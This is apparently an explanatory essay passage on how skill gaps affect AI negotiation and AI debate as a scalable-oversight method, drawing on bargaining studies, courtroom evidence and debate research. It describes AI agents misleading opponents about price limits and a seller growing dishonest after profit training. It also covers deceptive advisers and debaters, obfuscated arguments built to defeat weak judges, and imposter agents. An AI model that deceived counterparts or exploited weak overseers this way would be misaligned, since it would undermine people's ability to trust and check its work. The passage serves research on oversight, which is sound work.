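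For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. The agents chose which deals to pursue, so part of the price difference might reflect skill at finding good opportunities.

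In Project Deal, a better model helped about as much in buying as in selling, unlike in the simulated sales. The seller's larger role in the simulated sales may therefore come from that experiment's set-up or models. Some employees in Project Deal told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no detectable effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for those employees' higher asking prices.

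A third experiment shows that the value of a stronger agent depends on its opponent. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had a buyer agent and a seller agent negotiate the quantity and payment in a supply contract. The buyer knew whether demand would be high or low, while the seller knew only that both were equally likely. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. The researchers had GPT-5.2 negotiate against the smaller GPT-5-mini, both as buyer and as seller, and compared the results with those of each model negotiating against itself.

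| Buyer's share of the surplus | GPT-5.2 selling | GPT-5-mini selling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buying | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buying | 35.2% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2, the stronger model, got a larger share than GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller. As a buyer, it did 10.4 points better than GPT-5-mini when the seller was GPT-5-mini, but only 2.7 points better when the seller was GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 earned more as a seller partly by holding out longer. It earned $931 per contract when selling to GPT-5-mini, which earned only $680 when selling to GPT-5.2.

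Patience mattered more than skill in these pairings. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose through delay. The buyer's share averaged about 67% when the buyer lost less through delay and 26% when the seller did, a difference of roughly 40 points. Swapping the two models between the roles changed the buyer's share by 17 points.

General ability also didn't predict which model would win when models from different companies bargained. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was a flagship model like GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but it kept only 34% of the surplus when selling to GPT-5.2 and 21% when selling to Gemini. When two copies of Qwen3-Max bargained, the buyer got 91% of it. The copies had equal general ability, so the lopsided split must come from how the model behaves in each role.

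Keeping the opponent fixed helps separate an agent's skill from its opponent's. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested 13 models against a program with a hidden price limit, urgency and attitude. Where a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the surplus on average and GPT-4o-mini 19%. A simple rule that conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer captured 39%. Among the stronger models, general ability was again only a rough guide to bargaining performance. Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, captured 64%, slightly more than GPT-5.5's 61%.

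### When agents break their own limits

These losses are modest if the weaker party can refuse a harmful deal, but some agents couldn't reliably do so. Zhu and colleagues gave some buyers budgets below the seller's cost, so the right response was to walk away. Across all budgets, Qwen2.5-7B bought above its budget in 11.8% of cases and, as a seller, sold below cost in 7.9%. For o3, a much stronger model, the rates were 2.7% and 0.5%.

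Large budgets also led some buyers to overpay. Many buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, although their instructions said to avoid this unless necessary. If the budget was above the retail price, the seller sometimes raised its offer towards the budget, and the buyer paid more than the listed price without objecting.

In the supply-chain study, Liang and Xu told every agent to reject contracts that would lose it money. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the three flagship models never accepted such a contract, and the mid-tier models did so in 0.6% of negotiations. The weakest models did so in 19.2%, even though they faced no stronger opponent.

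Buyers made most of these mistakes. In 109 of 138 loss-making deals, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Parties evidently find it easier to keep to a limit they know than one they have to work out. A seller only has to compare the payment with its costs, while a buyer has to estimate how many units it will sell when demand is uncertain.

GPT-4o-mini accepted loss-making contracts in 36% of the supply-chain negotiations, but it never agreed to a deal when none was possible in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where its instructions set the limit as a single price. Of the other 12 models in those tests, 11 never did so either, and one did so in 0.17% of cases. Current models can therefore walk away reliably, at least from this simulated opponent and when they know their exact limit.

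A more aggressive opponent can still push an agent past its limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to maximise its profit as a seller, then had it bargain with an untrained copy. With one of the two training methods they tried, the average price ended up above the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better to refuse. Both agents started as the same model, so training on profit alone created the gap. The training also made the seller less honest about its own limit, although nothing in it rewarded dishonesty.

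Likewise, an outside option protects an agent only if the agent uses it. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models bargain with copies of themselves over a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. In an earlier experiment with the same house, people typically settled at $230,000, the middle of that range. The study tested six variants with different outside options and time pressure for each side. With full details of the house, GPT-4o-mini's typical price was $225,000 in every variant, and GPT-4.1-nano's stayed within about $1,000 of $235,000. The side with the better outside option did not get a better price with either model.

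### Knowing more without getting more

In several experiments from 2026, AI agents that knew the other side's limit did worse than their uninformed opponents. Bargaining theory generally predicts the opposite, that the better-informed party takes most of the surplus. For example, a seller who knows that the buyer would pay 100 can hold out for 99, while a buyer who can only guess at the seller's limit can't do the same.

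Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each bargaining with a copy of itself over groceries and other cheap goods. One agent knew both price limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range that its opponent's fell in. The agents were equally able, so they differed only in information. With all five models, the less informed agent got the larger share, between 58% and 70% of the surplus, whether it was buying or selling.

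The opening offers help to explain why. The uninformed agent didn't know its opponent's limit, so it usually opened with a price the opponent could never have accepted. The informed agent opened less aggressively than when both sides knew everything, and it conceded more. The uninformed agent's ignorance therefore worked much like a commitment to a tough position. The informed agent often misled its opponent about its own limit, but this didn't get it a better price.

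A negotiator can do worse after learning the other side's priorities, even when the negotiation covers many terms and that knowledge should be especially useful. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a Qwen model negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. They measured each side's result on a scale from 0, the worst deal it could accept, to 1, its ideal deal. When only the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the seller's result fell from 0.45 to 0.40, while the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. Informing only the buyer made almost no difference.

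The agents' written reasoning identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly, but sellers used this knowledge to give buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return. Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something they wanted in exchange before each offer, but this didn't make the deals more efficient. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

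Not every result fits this pattern. Zhang and colleagues gave some agents the best possible estimate of their simulated opponent's hidden limit, urgency and attitude, based on its behaviour so far. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and an ideal strategy, but telling the model the true values closed the gap completely. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing even from the true values. Stronger agents may thus be better at using an advantage if they know the facts for certain. The opponent also matters, since a simulated one follows fixed rules, whereas the uninformed agents in the grocery experiment bargained harder because of what they didn't know.

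Training can also teach a model to exploit the information it has. After Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer that was given both sides' price limits, it moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the surplus. Before training, this small model had not shown the informed side's usual disadvantage, so the result doesn't show that training would remove that disadvantage in larger models. But it does mean that ordinary models' weak use of information is poor protection for anyone bargaining with a model that developers have rewarded for winning.

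### What carries over to a judge

In Project Deal, people represented by Haiku got worse prices than those represented by Opus but hardly seemed to notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. These averages are weak evidence by themselves, because deals that are unfair in opposite directions can cancel out. But people were also about equally satisfied with their deals under either model. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When shown their results from all four markets, 17 of them preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

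Anthropic could see the loss because it had sold the same goods through both models and compared the prices. A user who receives only one answer from an AI system has nothing to compare it with, and her satisfaction is weak evidence of whether a better overseer would have rejected it.

The right to walk away carries over less easily. A judge who has to choose between two answers has no outside option, however unsure she is, unless the rules let her abstain. Suppose that accepting a right answer is worth 1, accepting a wrong one costs 3, and abstaining is worth 0. If her chosen answer has a probability p of being right, accepting it is worth on average

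p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

If a judge gains 1 point for accepting a right answer, loses 3 for accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 for abstaining, she should accept an answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. When the likelier of two answers has a 60% chance of being right, a judge who is forced to choose loses 0.6 points on average, while one who abstains loses nothing. A judge who grades a single answer can protect herself in much the same way by rejecting it, but she will then deny credit to some right answers.

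Abstaining protects the judge only if her estimate of p, the chance that the answer is right, is sound. The bicycle seller knows before bargaining starts that she needs 60, and nothing the buyer says about the bicycle changes that. The judge's limit depends on her estimate of p, which the persuader tries to change. If a skilled argument raises her confidence from 60% to 90% while the true chance stays at 60%, she expects to gain 0.6 by accepting but loses 0.6 on average. She is more like the supply-chain buyers, who had to estimate their own limits and often got them wrong, except that her opponent also influences her estimate.

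A judge can also be too cautious. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini never agreed to an impossible deal but closed only 52% of the possible ones, while nearly all the other models closed at least 95%. A judge who abstains whenever she can't evaluate an argument may avoid most false positives but leave half the cases undecided.

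## Advocates of unequal skill before one judge

A persuader who has inflated a judge's confidence can lose that advantage if an opponent points out the flaws in his case. Courts and AI debate both depend on such opponents. But opponents only help if they can find the flaws and explain them, so the verdict may depend on the skill gap between the two advocates.

### Opposed interests and a naive judge

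In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when a decision-maker can rely on people who have a stake in her decision. In their model, these people know the relevant facts and can prove them, and they can withhold facts but can't forge any.

A shrewd judge can learn the truth from one interested party. Suppose a buyer knows that a seller has an inspection report on his car. If he doesn't show it, she assumes the worst, since anyone with a good report would have shown it. Even the seller of a mediocre car then does better by showing his report, because otherwise she will assume the car is a wreck. She learns the car's condition, but only because she knows what the seller could have shown her and what he wants.

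A naive judge accepts the facts she is shown and doesn't ask what the parties left out. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition between the parties protects her if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Whenever she is about to decide wrongly, some party would gain from the right decision and can prove the facts that lead to it. Competition doesn't protect her when both parties want the same decision, because they will hide the same facts.

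Suppose the judge in a damages claim starts from an award of £60,000 and adjusts it for each document she sees. Two documents favour the claimant and should raise the award by £20,000 and £10,000, while two others favour the defendant and should lower it by £25,000 and £15,000. Each side shows only the documents that help it, but together they show all four, so the judge reaches the correct award of £50,000 without considering either side's motives.

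If the defendant's lawyer overlooks the document worth £25,000, the award rises to £75,000. If the claimant's lawyer also overlooks the one worth £20,000, the award falls to £55,000. Two poor lawyers do less harm in this case than one good lawyer facing a poor one, because their omissions partly cancel out. Milgrom and Roberts's result doesn't cover this problem, because it assumes that both sides can obtain and present whatever helps them. A shrewd judge could ask why the defendant had produced so little, but only if she knew what evidence to expect.

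The ban on forgery matters too. In later economic models that let the parties misreport facts at some cost, the judge can end up learning only part of what both parties know. She can also learn everything, but only if she holds strange beliefs, such as that a party who departs from the expected behaviour is deliberately harming itself.

### Lawyers assigned by lot

A lawyer's win rate is poor evidence of her skill, because good lawyers may attract strong cases or take on unusually hard ones. Some courts assign lawyers to defendants at random, or nearly so, which avoids this problem.

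In Philadelphia, one in five murder defendants too poor to hire a lawyer got a public defender, and the rest got private lawyers appointed by the court. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) found that the public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%. The study's main sample had 3,412 defendants.

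Skill at arguing in court may not be the main reason for the gap. Anderson and Heaton discuss conflicts of interest, the appointed lawyers' relative isolation, and differences in pay for lawyers, investigators and experts. Defendants obtain evidence through investigators and experts, so some of the gap may come from missing evidence, as with the overlooked document in the damages claim.

In *Make or Buy?*, Shem-Tov came closer to holding the evidence fixed by comparing San Francisco co-defendants in the same case, some with public defenders and others with appointed private lawyers. Public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of sentences by 10%.

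Both studies compare two systems of providing lawyers, but others compare individual lawyers within one system. In *The Luck of the Draw*, Abrams and Yoon (2007) used the random assignment of felony cases in the Las Vegas public defender's office to separate lawyers' ability from the choice of cases. They report that a lawyer with ten years in the office reduced the average time her clients spent locked up by 17% compared with a lawyer in her first year. The law school a lawyer had attended made no detectable difference. In *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (2008), they predicted sentence length from the features of the case and the defendant, and found that adding the lawyer's identity doubled the predictive power.

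Newer evidence from Texas contradicts the finding on experience. In *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) studied 180 private lawyers whom Travis County assigned to poor defendants in rotation. They estimated each lawyer's effect on the chance that a misdemeanour charge would be dismissed. Of the 20,895 charges, 53% were dismissed. The dismissal rate was about 6 percentage points higher for a lawyer at the 90th percentile than for one at the 10th. The better lawyers had less experience on average and were less likely to have attended a top law school.

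These results may be compatible. The Las Vegas figure compares veterans with beginners, but the average Texas lawyer had 21 years of experience, so Texas had few beginners to compare. The pay and the seriousness of the charges also differed. Credentials also don't reliably indicate a lawyer's skill. Mikdash and colleagues found that all the characteristics they could observe explained little of the variation between lawyers.

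They also found that the lawyer mattered most in legally ambiguous cases, as one would expect if skill has little effect when the evidence clearly favors one side. The effect of a skill gap also depended on whom the lawyer represented, since the same difference in lawyer quality raised dismissals by about 4 points for Black defendants and 2 for White defendants.

Much of this advantage may not have come from persuading judges, because the advocates' skill was partly skill at bargaining. Abrams and Yoon found signs that plea bargaining explains part of the difference in sentences, and Mikdash and colleagues' evidence points to work before trial, such as dealings with prosecutors.

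The studies also don't show which outcomes were correct, though random assignment implies that some were wrong. Suppose that courts convicted 50 of every 100 defendants with appointed lawyers. A 19% reduction would mean about 40 convictions per 100 with public defenders. Because lawyers were assigned at random, the two groups should contain about the same number of people who deserved conviction. If that number is 50, public defenders got about ten guilty people off, whereas if it is 40, about ten innocent people were convicted with appointed lawyers. Any number in between still implies at least ten errors in 200 cases. The lawyers' skill therefore changed the error rate, but these figures don't show whether better defence made verdicts more accurate.

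### Repeat players

In a 1974 essay on why wealthier parties tend to win, Marc Galanter gave a broader reason to expect unequal advocacy. Some parties, such as insurers and prosecutors, go to court regularly, while others may go once in their lives. The repeat players know the procedure, have specialists at hand and build relationships with court officials. They can also plan beyond the current case, settling those they might lose and fighting those likely to set a favourable precedent.

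The same idea applies to lawyers who appear repeatedly before the US Supreme Court. The political scientist Kevin McGuire found in 1995 that the side with the more experienced lawyer won more often. In 2006 Timothy Johnson, Paul Wahlbeck and James Spriggs studied the grades Justice Harry Blackmun privately gave lawyers' oral arguments. They found that the justices voted more often for the side whose lawyer had the higher grade, even after adjusting for the justices' political leanings.

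Supreme Court lawyers, however, are not assigned at random. Experienced lawyers can turn down weak cases, and the lawyers who represent the federal government choose which of its defeats to appeal. The Court also selects its own cases and reverses the lower court in most of them, so a lawyer who usually represents the party that appealed will win often regardless of her skill. Blackmun's grades measure the argument more directly, but a strong case is easier to argue well, and a judge may think better of an argument she already agrees with. These studies fit the idea that skill sways even expert judges, but they are much weaker evidence for it than random assignment provides.

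### Debating contests, human and AI

Competitive debating offers surprisingly little evidence on this question, even though thousands of teams of unequal skill argue before judges every year. *Debatrix* (2024), which tests AI judges, includes 22 debates from the knockout rounds of the world, European and North American university championships. Two teams argue on each side in these debates, but all four compete with one another, so a team can win while the other team on its side loses. The records contain only the winning teams, so they can't show how often individual judges agreed or whether the winners would also have won from the opposite side.

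To learn whether the winning team would also have won from the other side, the organisers of a debate tournament would have to make the same teams debate the same motion again with the sides reversed, which they have no reason to do. Judges decide who debated better, and most motions have no known right answer, so even complete agreement between judges would show only that they recognised the same skill.

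Experiments have studied speaking order more, with conflicting results. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges chose the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. An AI judge in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) favoured the second speaker when each debater could read the other's latest argument before replying. For group discussions between models, *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that a strong model grouped with two weak ones had 21 points more influence on the outcome when it spoke first instead of last, though the group's accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. Any comparison of unequal advocates therefore has to balance the speaking order, because otherwise an advantage from speaking position may look like skill.

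AI experiments can make the swaps that tournaments don't, but their designers have usually avoided unequal debaters. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei warn that debate relies on the two sides being roughly matched, because a much stronger debater may tell lies that the other can't refute. They suggest using one model for both sides. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate to the board game Go and predicts that a stronger debater, like a stronger Go player, can win from a worse position. By that reasoning, a weaker debater who is right becomes less likely to win as the skill gap grows.

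Carro and colleagues had four models of unequal skill (OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debate 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions before a less capable judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the main comparison, the debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously. Every pair argued each question from both sides, and the judge read the arguments in both orders.

The strongest debater, o3, won more than 70% of the time. Its Elo rating was +110.7 and Claude Sonnet 4's was +12.9, which gives o3 about a 64% chance of beating Claude. GPT-4o and Gemini rated below zero. In the sequential debates, the second speaker had a clear advantage in every pairing except o3 against Gemini, which suggests that a large enough skill gap can outweigh the speaking order.

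But the judge's choices depended more on the position than on the debater. Across all the pairings, it picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, even though the debaters swapped sides. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a large part.

These questions have no agreed answers, so o3's wins may have made the judge's verdicts better or worse. The debaters were more persuasive when they defended positions they had endorsed beforehand, which gives some hope that honesty helps. But a strong debater who sincerely believes something false would have the same advantage.

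### Deception Chess

A strong computer program can identify better and worse chess moves, which makes it possible to check who gave good advice. Members of an online forum used this in an experiment they called Deception Chess. A weak player faced a computer opponent stronger than him but weaker than his three human advisers. One adviser wanted him to win and the other two wanted him to lose, but he didn't know which was which.

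The advisers in each game were about equally strong, so the dishonest side's advantage came from having more advisers. The organiser estimated that the first player would have an official US rating of 800 to 900 and the advisers 1,500 to 1,600. With a gap of 700 points, the Elo formula gives an adviser about a 98% chance of beating the player.

The player won anyway, but he ended the game 70% confident that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. The deceivers had mostly recommended good moves early on to gain his trust, and one of them talked him out of a bad move that the honest adviser had mistakenly suggested. Near the end, the honest adviser found a pawn move that would have simplified the game into a win, but it looked like a sacrifice and everyone distrusted it. The player chose another move and won more slowly.

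The second player was new to chess, while his advisers were rated roughly 1,900. Running short of time, he followed a deceiver's advice to capture a rook, despite the honest adviser's protests. He lost his queen on the next move and was then checkmated. He said afterwards that he was sure this adviser was lying, but he hadn't realised there were two liars.

The organiser noticed that the wider skill gap changed how the advisers argued. They couldn't discuss sequences of more than a move or two with a beginner, so they relied on general principles, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify his suggestions. A liar can nearly always find a sound principle that supports a bad move. The move is usually bad because of a specific reply several moves later, and the beginner couldn't follow an explanation of it.

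This account of how an honest advocate loses his advantage is plausible, but it comes from just two games. The second player struggled with chess notation and the clock, so he might have lost even with three honest advisers. The organiser never ran such a game for comparison.

Later, more controlled experiments support the worry about deceivers, though not the worry about the size of the skill gap. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) had copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro choose chess moves together. A single deceiver could erase the group's gains from working together. Warning the agents that there might be an imposter also caused problems, because they tended to treat the warning as evidence that there was one. Suspicion similarly hurt the first Deception Chess player when it led him to pass up the pawn move.

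A deceiver can also gain influence by choosing when to lie. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) found that an adviser benefits from lying when people are ignoring him, because he has little influence left to lose. An adviser who used this strategy outcompeted an honest one with both individuals and groups. Two equally knowledgeable advocates may therefore have unequal influence if only one is willing to deceive.

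### Whether honesty pays

In all these contests, a stronger advocate might win because he is more often right or because he wins whichever side he takes. A measure that Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call the agent score difference helps to separate the two. It compares how far a judge believes a model when it argues for the right answer with how far she believes the same model when it argues for the wrong one:

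agent score difference = log p_T − log p_F

Here p_T is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after the model has argued for it, and p_F is the probability she gives to the wrong answer after the model has argued for that one. Suppose a consultant brings her to 80% confidence in the right answer when it tells the truth and 60% confidence in the wrong answer when it lies. The score is then log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. The two probabilities add up to more than 100% because they come from separate conversations. A score of zero means that lying works as well as telling the truth, and a negative score means that lying works better.

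The judge's accuracy can hide this, for example in open consultancy, where the model chooses which answer to defend. When Sudhir and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet that choice on school mathematics problems, it picked the right answer over 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it told her would have been right just as often, but her agent score difference would be zero because she would have believed it equally when it defended a wrong answer. Her accuracy would fall if the model chose to defend wrong answers more often.

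They tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with calculators, making the arguments. For the results, they replaced the logarithms with a scoring rule that avoids infinite values. The score is then twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it can't exceed 2.

| Arrangement | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, with the model rewarded for agreeing with her | 1.24 |
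| One argument from one model | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |

In consultancy, the judge gave the consultant's answer only about 14 to 18 percentage points more probability when it was right than when it was wrong. In debate, the difference was about 70 points. But most of that difference existed before the debate, because the judge could solve many of the problems herself. Debate improved on her unaided score by only about 0.15.

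Both debaters in these tests were the same model, so the judge reads the same debate whichever of them is telling the truth, and the agent score difference measures her accuracy. When the debaters are unequal, it no longer does. Suppose two equal debaters face a judge who gives the right answer 70% on average and the wrong one 30%. Each debater's agent score difference, in the original logarithmic version, is log 0.7 − log 0.3, or about 0.85. If a far stronger debater replaces one of them and brings the judge to 95% when he is right and 80% when he is wrong, his agent score difference is only log 0.95 − log 0.8, or about 0.17. He still does slightly better when he is right, but he can win comfortably when he is wrong, so training him on this judge's verdicts would give him little reason to prefer the truth.

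## Why an equally strong opponent could make up for a weak judge

If the debaters are equally skilled, neither can win merely by being the better advocate, but the judge may still be far weaker than both. The original case for AI debate is that she can reach the right verdict anyway, because she only has to follow the one step on which the debaters end up disagreeing, not the whole argument.

### From a long argument to one step

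In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei rest their proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In their example, a judge asks where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument and leave out other considerations, such as the beaches. But each has made the strongest argument it could find, so the result is also evidence about the arguments they left out. Similarly, an amateur who can't tell a good move in Go from a bad one can watch two professionals play and learn from the final score which player is probably better.

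Debaters can also narrow a dispute over a long chain of reasoning to a single step. Suppose an AI system, the proposer, adds up 1,024 transactions in a company's accounts and reports the closing balance. It makes one mistake, entering a £500 payment as £50 at transaction 700. A second system, the critic, disputes the closing balance, and the judge doesn't have time to check all 1,024 sums.

The proposer therefore states the balance after 512 transactions. The critic accepts this figure, so the mistake must come later. The proposer then states the balance after 768 transactions, which the critic disputes, so the mistake must lie between transactions 513 and 768. Each answer halves the disputed part:

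1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After ten halvings, the two systems agree on the balance after transaction 699 and disagree on the balance after transaction 700. The judge checks one subtraction and rules for the critic. If the accounts had been correct, a lying critic would have had to dispute a correct balance somewhere, and the judge would have found no error in the last step.

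Doubling the length of the argument adds only one halving, so an argument with a million steps needs about 20 halvings. A judge who instead checked one random step of a 1,024-step argument would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the mistake.

If the debaters play perfectly, the judge's skill matters only at the last step. If she judges single steps correctly 90% of the time, she reaches the right verdict 90% of the time, whether the debaters are slightly or vastly more able than she is. Irving, Christiano and Amodei conclude that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve. They leave open whether people are above that threshold.

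### What the argument assumes

The honest debater has to be able to find the flaw. In the accounts example, the critic could work out every balance itself. If it instead picked the correct half only 95% of the time, its chance of being right all ten times would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. After any wrong choice, the debate would end on a correct step and the judge would accept the faulty accounts. With 20 halvings, the critic's chance would fall to 36%.

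The judge has to decide the last step correctly, but she may be able to do so without understanding the subject. Irving, Christiano and Amodei imagine a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters reduce to a single inference about mathematical objects she has never heard of. She may still see that the conclusion follows from statements both debaters accept. But the three researchers aren't sure that people are good at checking sentences full of unfamiliar words, and people's mistakes can be systematic. Halving also fails when chance affects every step, as in a weather simulation. A dishonest debater can choose a slightly convenient outcome each time, so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

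The debaters also have to oppose each other. Trainers have no independent measure of honesty, so if they tried to reward both debaters for being honest, the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. When one side's gain is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's lies. They may still give the same answer if both think it is right.

### The complexity result

Irving, Christiano and Amodei use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to make the argument precise. They model the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

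This program can solve the problems in the class P by itself. If one debater gives it a solution to check, it can also solve problems in the class NP, such as large Sudoku puzzles, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A second debater who can attack the solution extends the range of problems further, as does each additional round of attack and reply. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes.

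For example, the proposer might claim to know how many prime numbers there are below 10¹⁰⁰. It gives a count for each half of the range, the critic says which count is wrong, and they repeat this with the disputed half. After only about 333 halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime.

But no real debater could play this game, because the fastest known way to count those primes takes around 10⁵⁰ steps. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who always make the best move, and a judge who never errs. Irving, Christiano and Amodei call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

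### Flaws that neither side can find

Paul Christiano and Elizabeth Barnes tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, and blocked several dishonest tactics. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Cross-examination prevents this with AI debaters, because the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved earlier, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. If the copy's answers conflict with what the debater now says, the judge can see the inconsistency.

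In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem they could not fix, called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments that both debaters know are wrong, although neither can find the flaw.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it must have smaller factors, but nobody knows them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none. He picks a number X and argues that there are no factors below X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but an honest opponent can't reliably tell which, because if she could, she would be able to find the factors. She can only guess, and in a long argument she is very unlikely to guess right every time. If the critic in the accounts example had guessed at every halving, it would have reached the false step in one of every 1,024 debates, on average.

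Equal skill doesn't help here, because neither debater knows where the flaw in the dishonest debater's argument is. Both may be unable to refute the argument, even though it takes little effort to build.

The judge also can't reject every argument that one side calls flawed without identifying the flaw, because a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a long, correct proof. Checking a few steps will rarely show the judge which side is lying, since those steps will almost always be correct either way.

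A judge might learn to spot the trick with factors, but Barnes and Christiano built less obvious obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied. To make one, the debater picks a claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. He assumes the claim and repeats the process. If his answer is wrong, he soon has enough false assumptions to support it.

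Honest arguments on the same questions were also long. Two of them contained about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final claim.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when a random search would find a flaw. The argument has to be either fairly short or robust enough that only a large number of flaws could overturn it. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

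### Writing out every step

A flaw is easier to find if the proposer has to write out the whole argument in steps simple enough for a person to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a method in which the critic reads all these steps and points to one it thinks is false, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computing power than solving the problem takes, and the judge answers a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is.

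This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The original proposal required debaters of roughly equal strength, but here a gap between them does no harm, because a much stronger dishonest debater still has to write down a false step, which a weaker critic can check.

The method also covers questions people disagree about, such as whether a study of caffeine and learning has a clear methodological flaw. The proposer predicts what share of people would see a flaw, say three quarters. If the critic disputes the prediction, the trainers ask a group of people, and the proposer wins if the actual share is close enough.

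This works well only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to such judgements. If shifting the probability of every judgement by one percentage point can shift the conclusion's probability by up to K points, the number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K. If K grows in proportion to the length of the argument, debate saves no work.

The main drawback is how much the model has to write. A model that had programmed a complex piece of software would have to explain in advance why every part of it worked. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model's own reasoning may be quite short while the version that people can check is too long for the model to produce. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens if human judges are wrong about some questions.

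### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the critic find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its argument into a few smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If it is right, it earns a reward proportional to the error. The prover then splits that claim further, and at the end a person judges a claim simple enough to decide directly.

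Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one is false, and neither model can identify the false one. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover can only pick a claim at random, so it will probably choose a true one, and the estimate will be just 10 percentage points off. If the prover hides the flaw among ten claims again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover gains almost nothing, and the estimator can safely give the prover's overall conclusion a low probability.

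A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. If all ten claims are true, the estimator can pretend that one is false and give each a 10% chance of being false. Each estimate is only slightly wrong, but together they discredit a correct conclusion.

The method therefore works only for arguments that small errors can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability and measure it with ρ (rho). If each claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε probability of changing. An argument that needs all ten of its claims has a ρ of 10.

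An argument that rests on a majority can do much better. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the majority decides. To reverse the conclusion, at least a quarter of the favourable studies, or one sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong. If a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, chosen at random, each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change. ρ is therefore 4, regardless of the number of studies.

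If the prover can't find a stable way to argue for a right answer, it loses and the method rejects that answer. This instability makes the method less useful but not less safe, because the honest estimator can still defeat wrong answers, which would be more harmful to accept.

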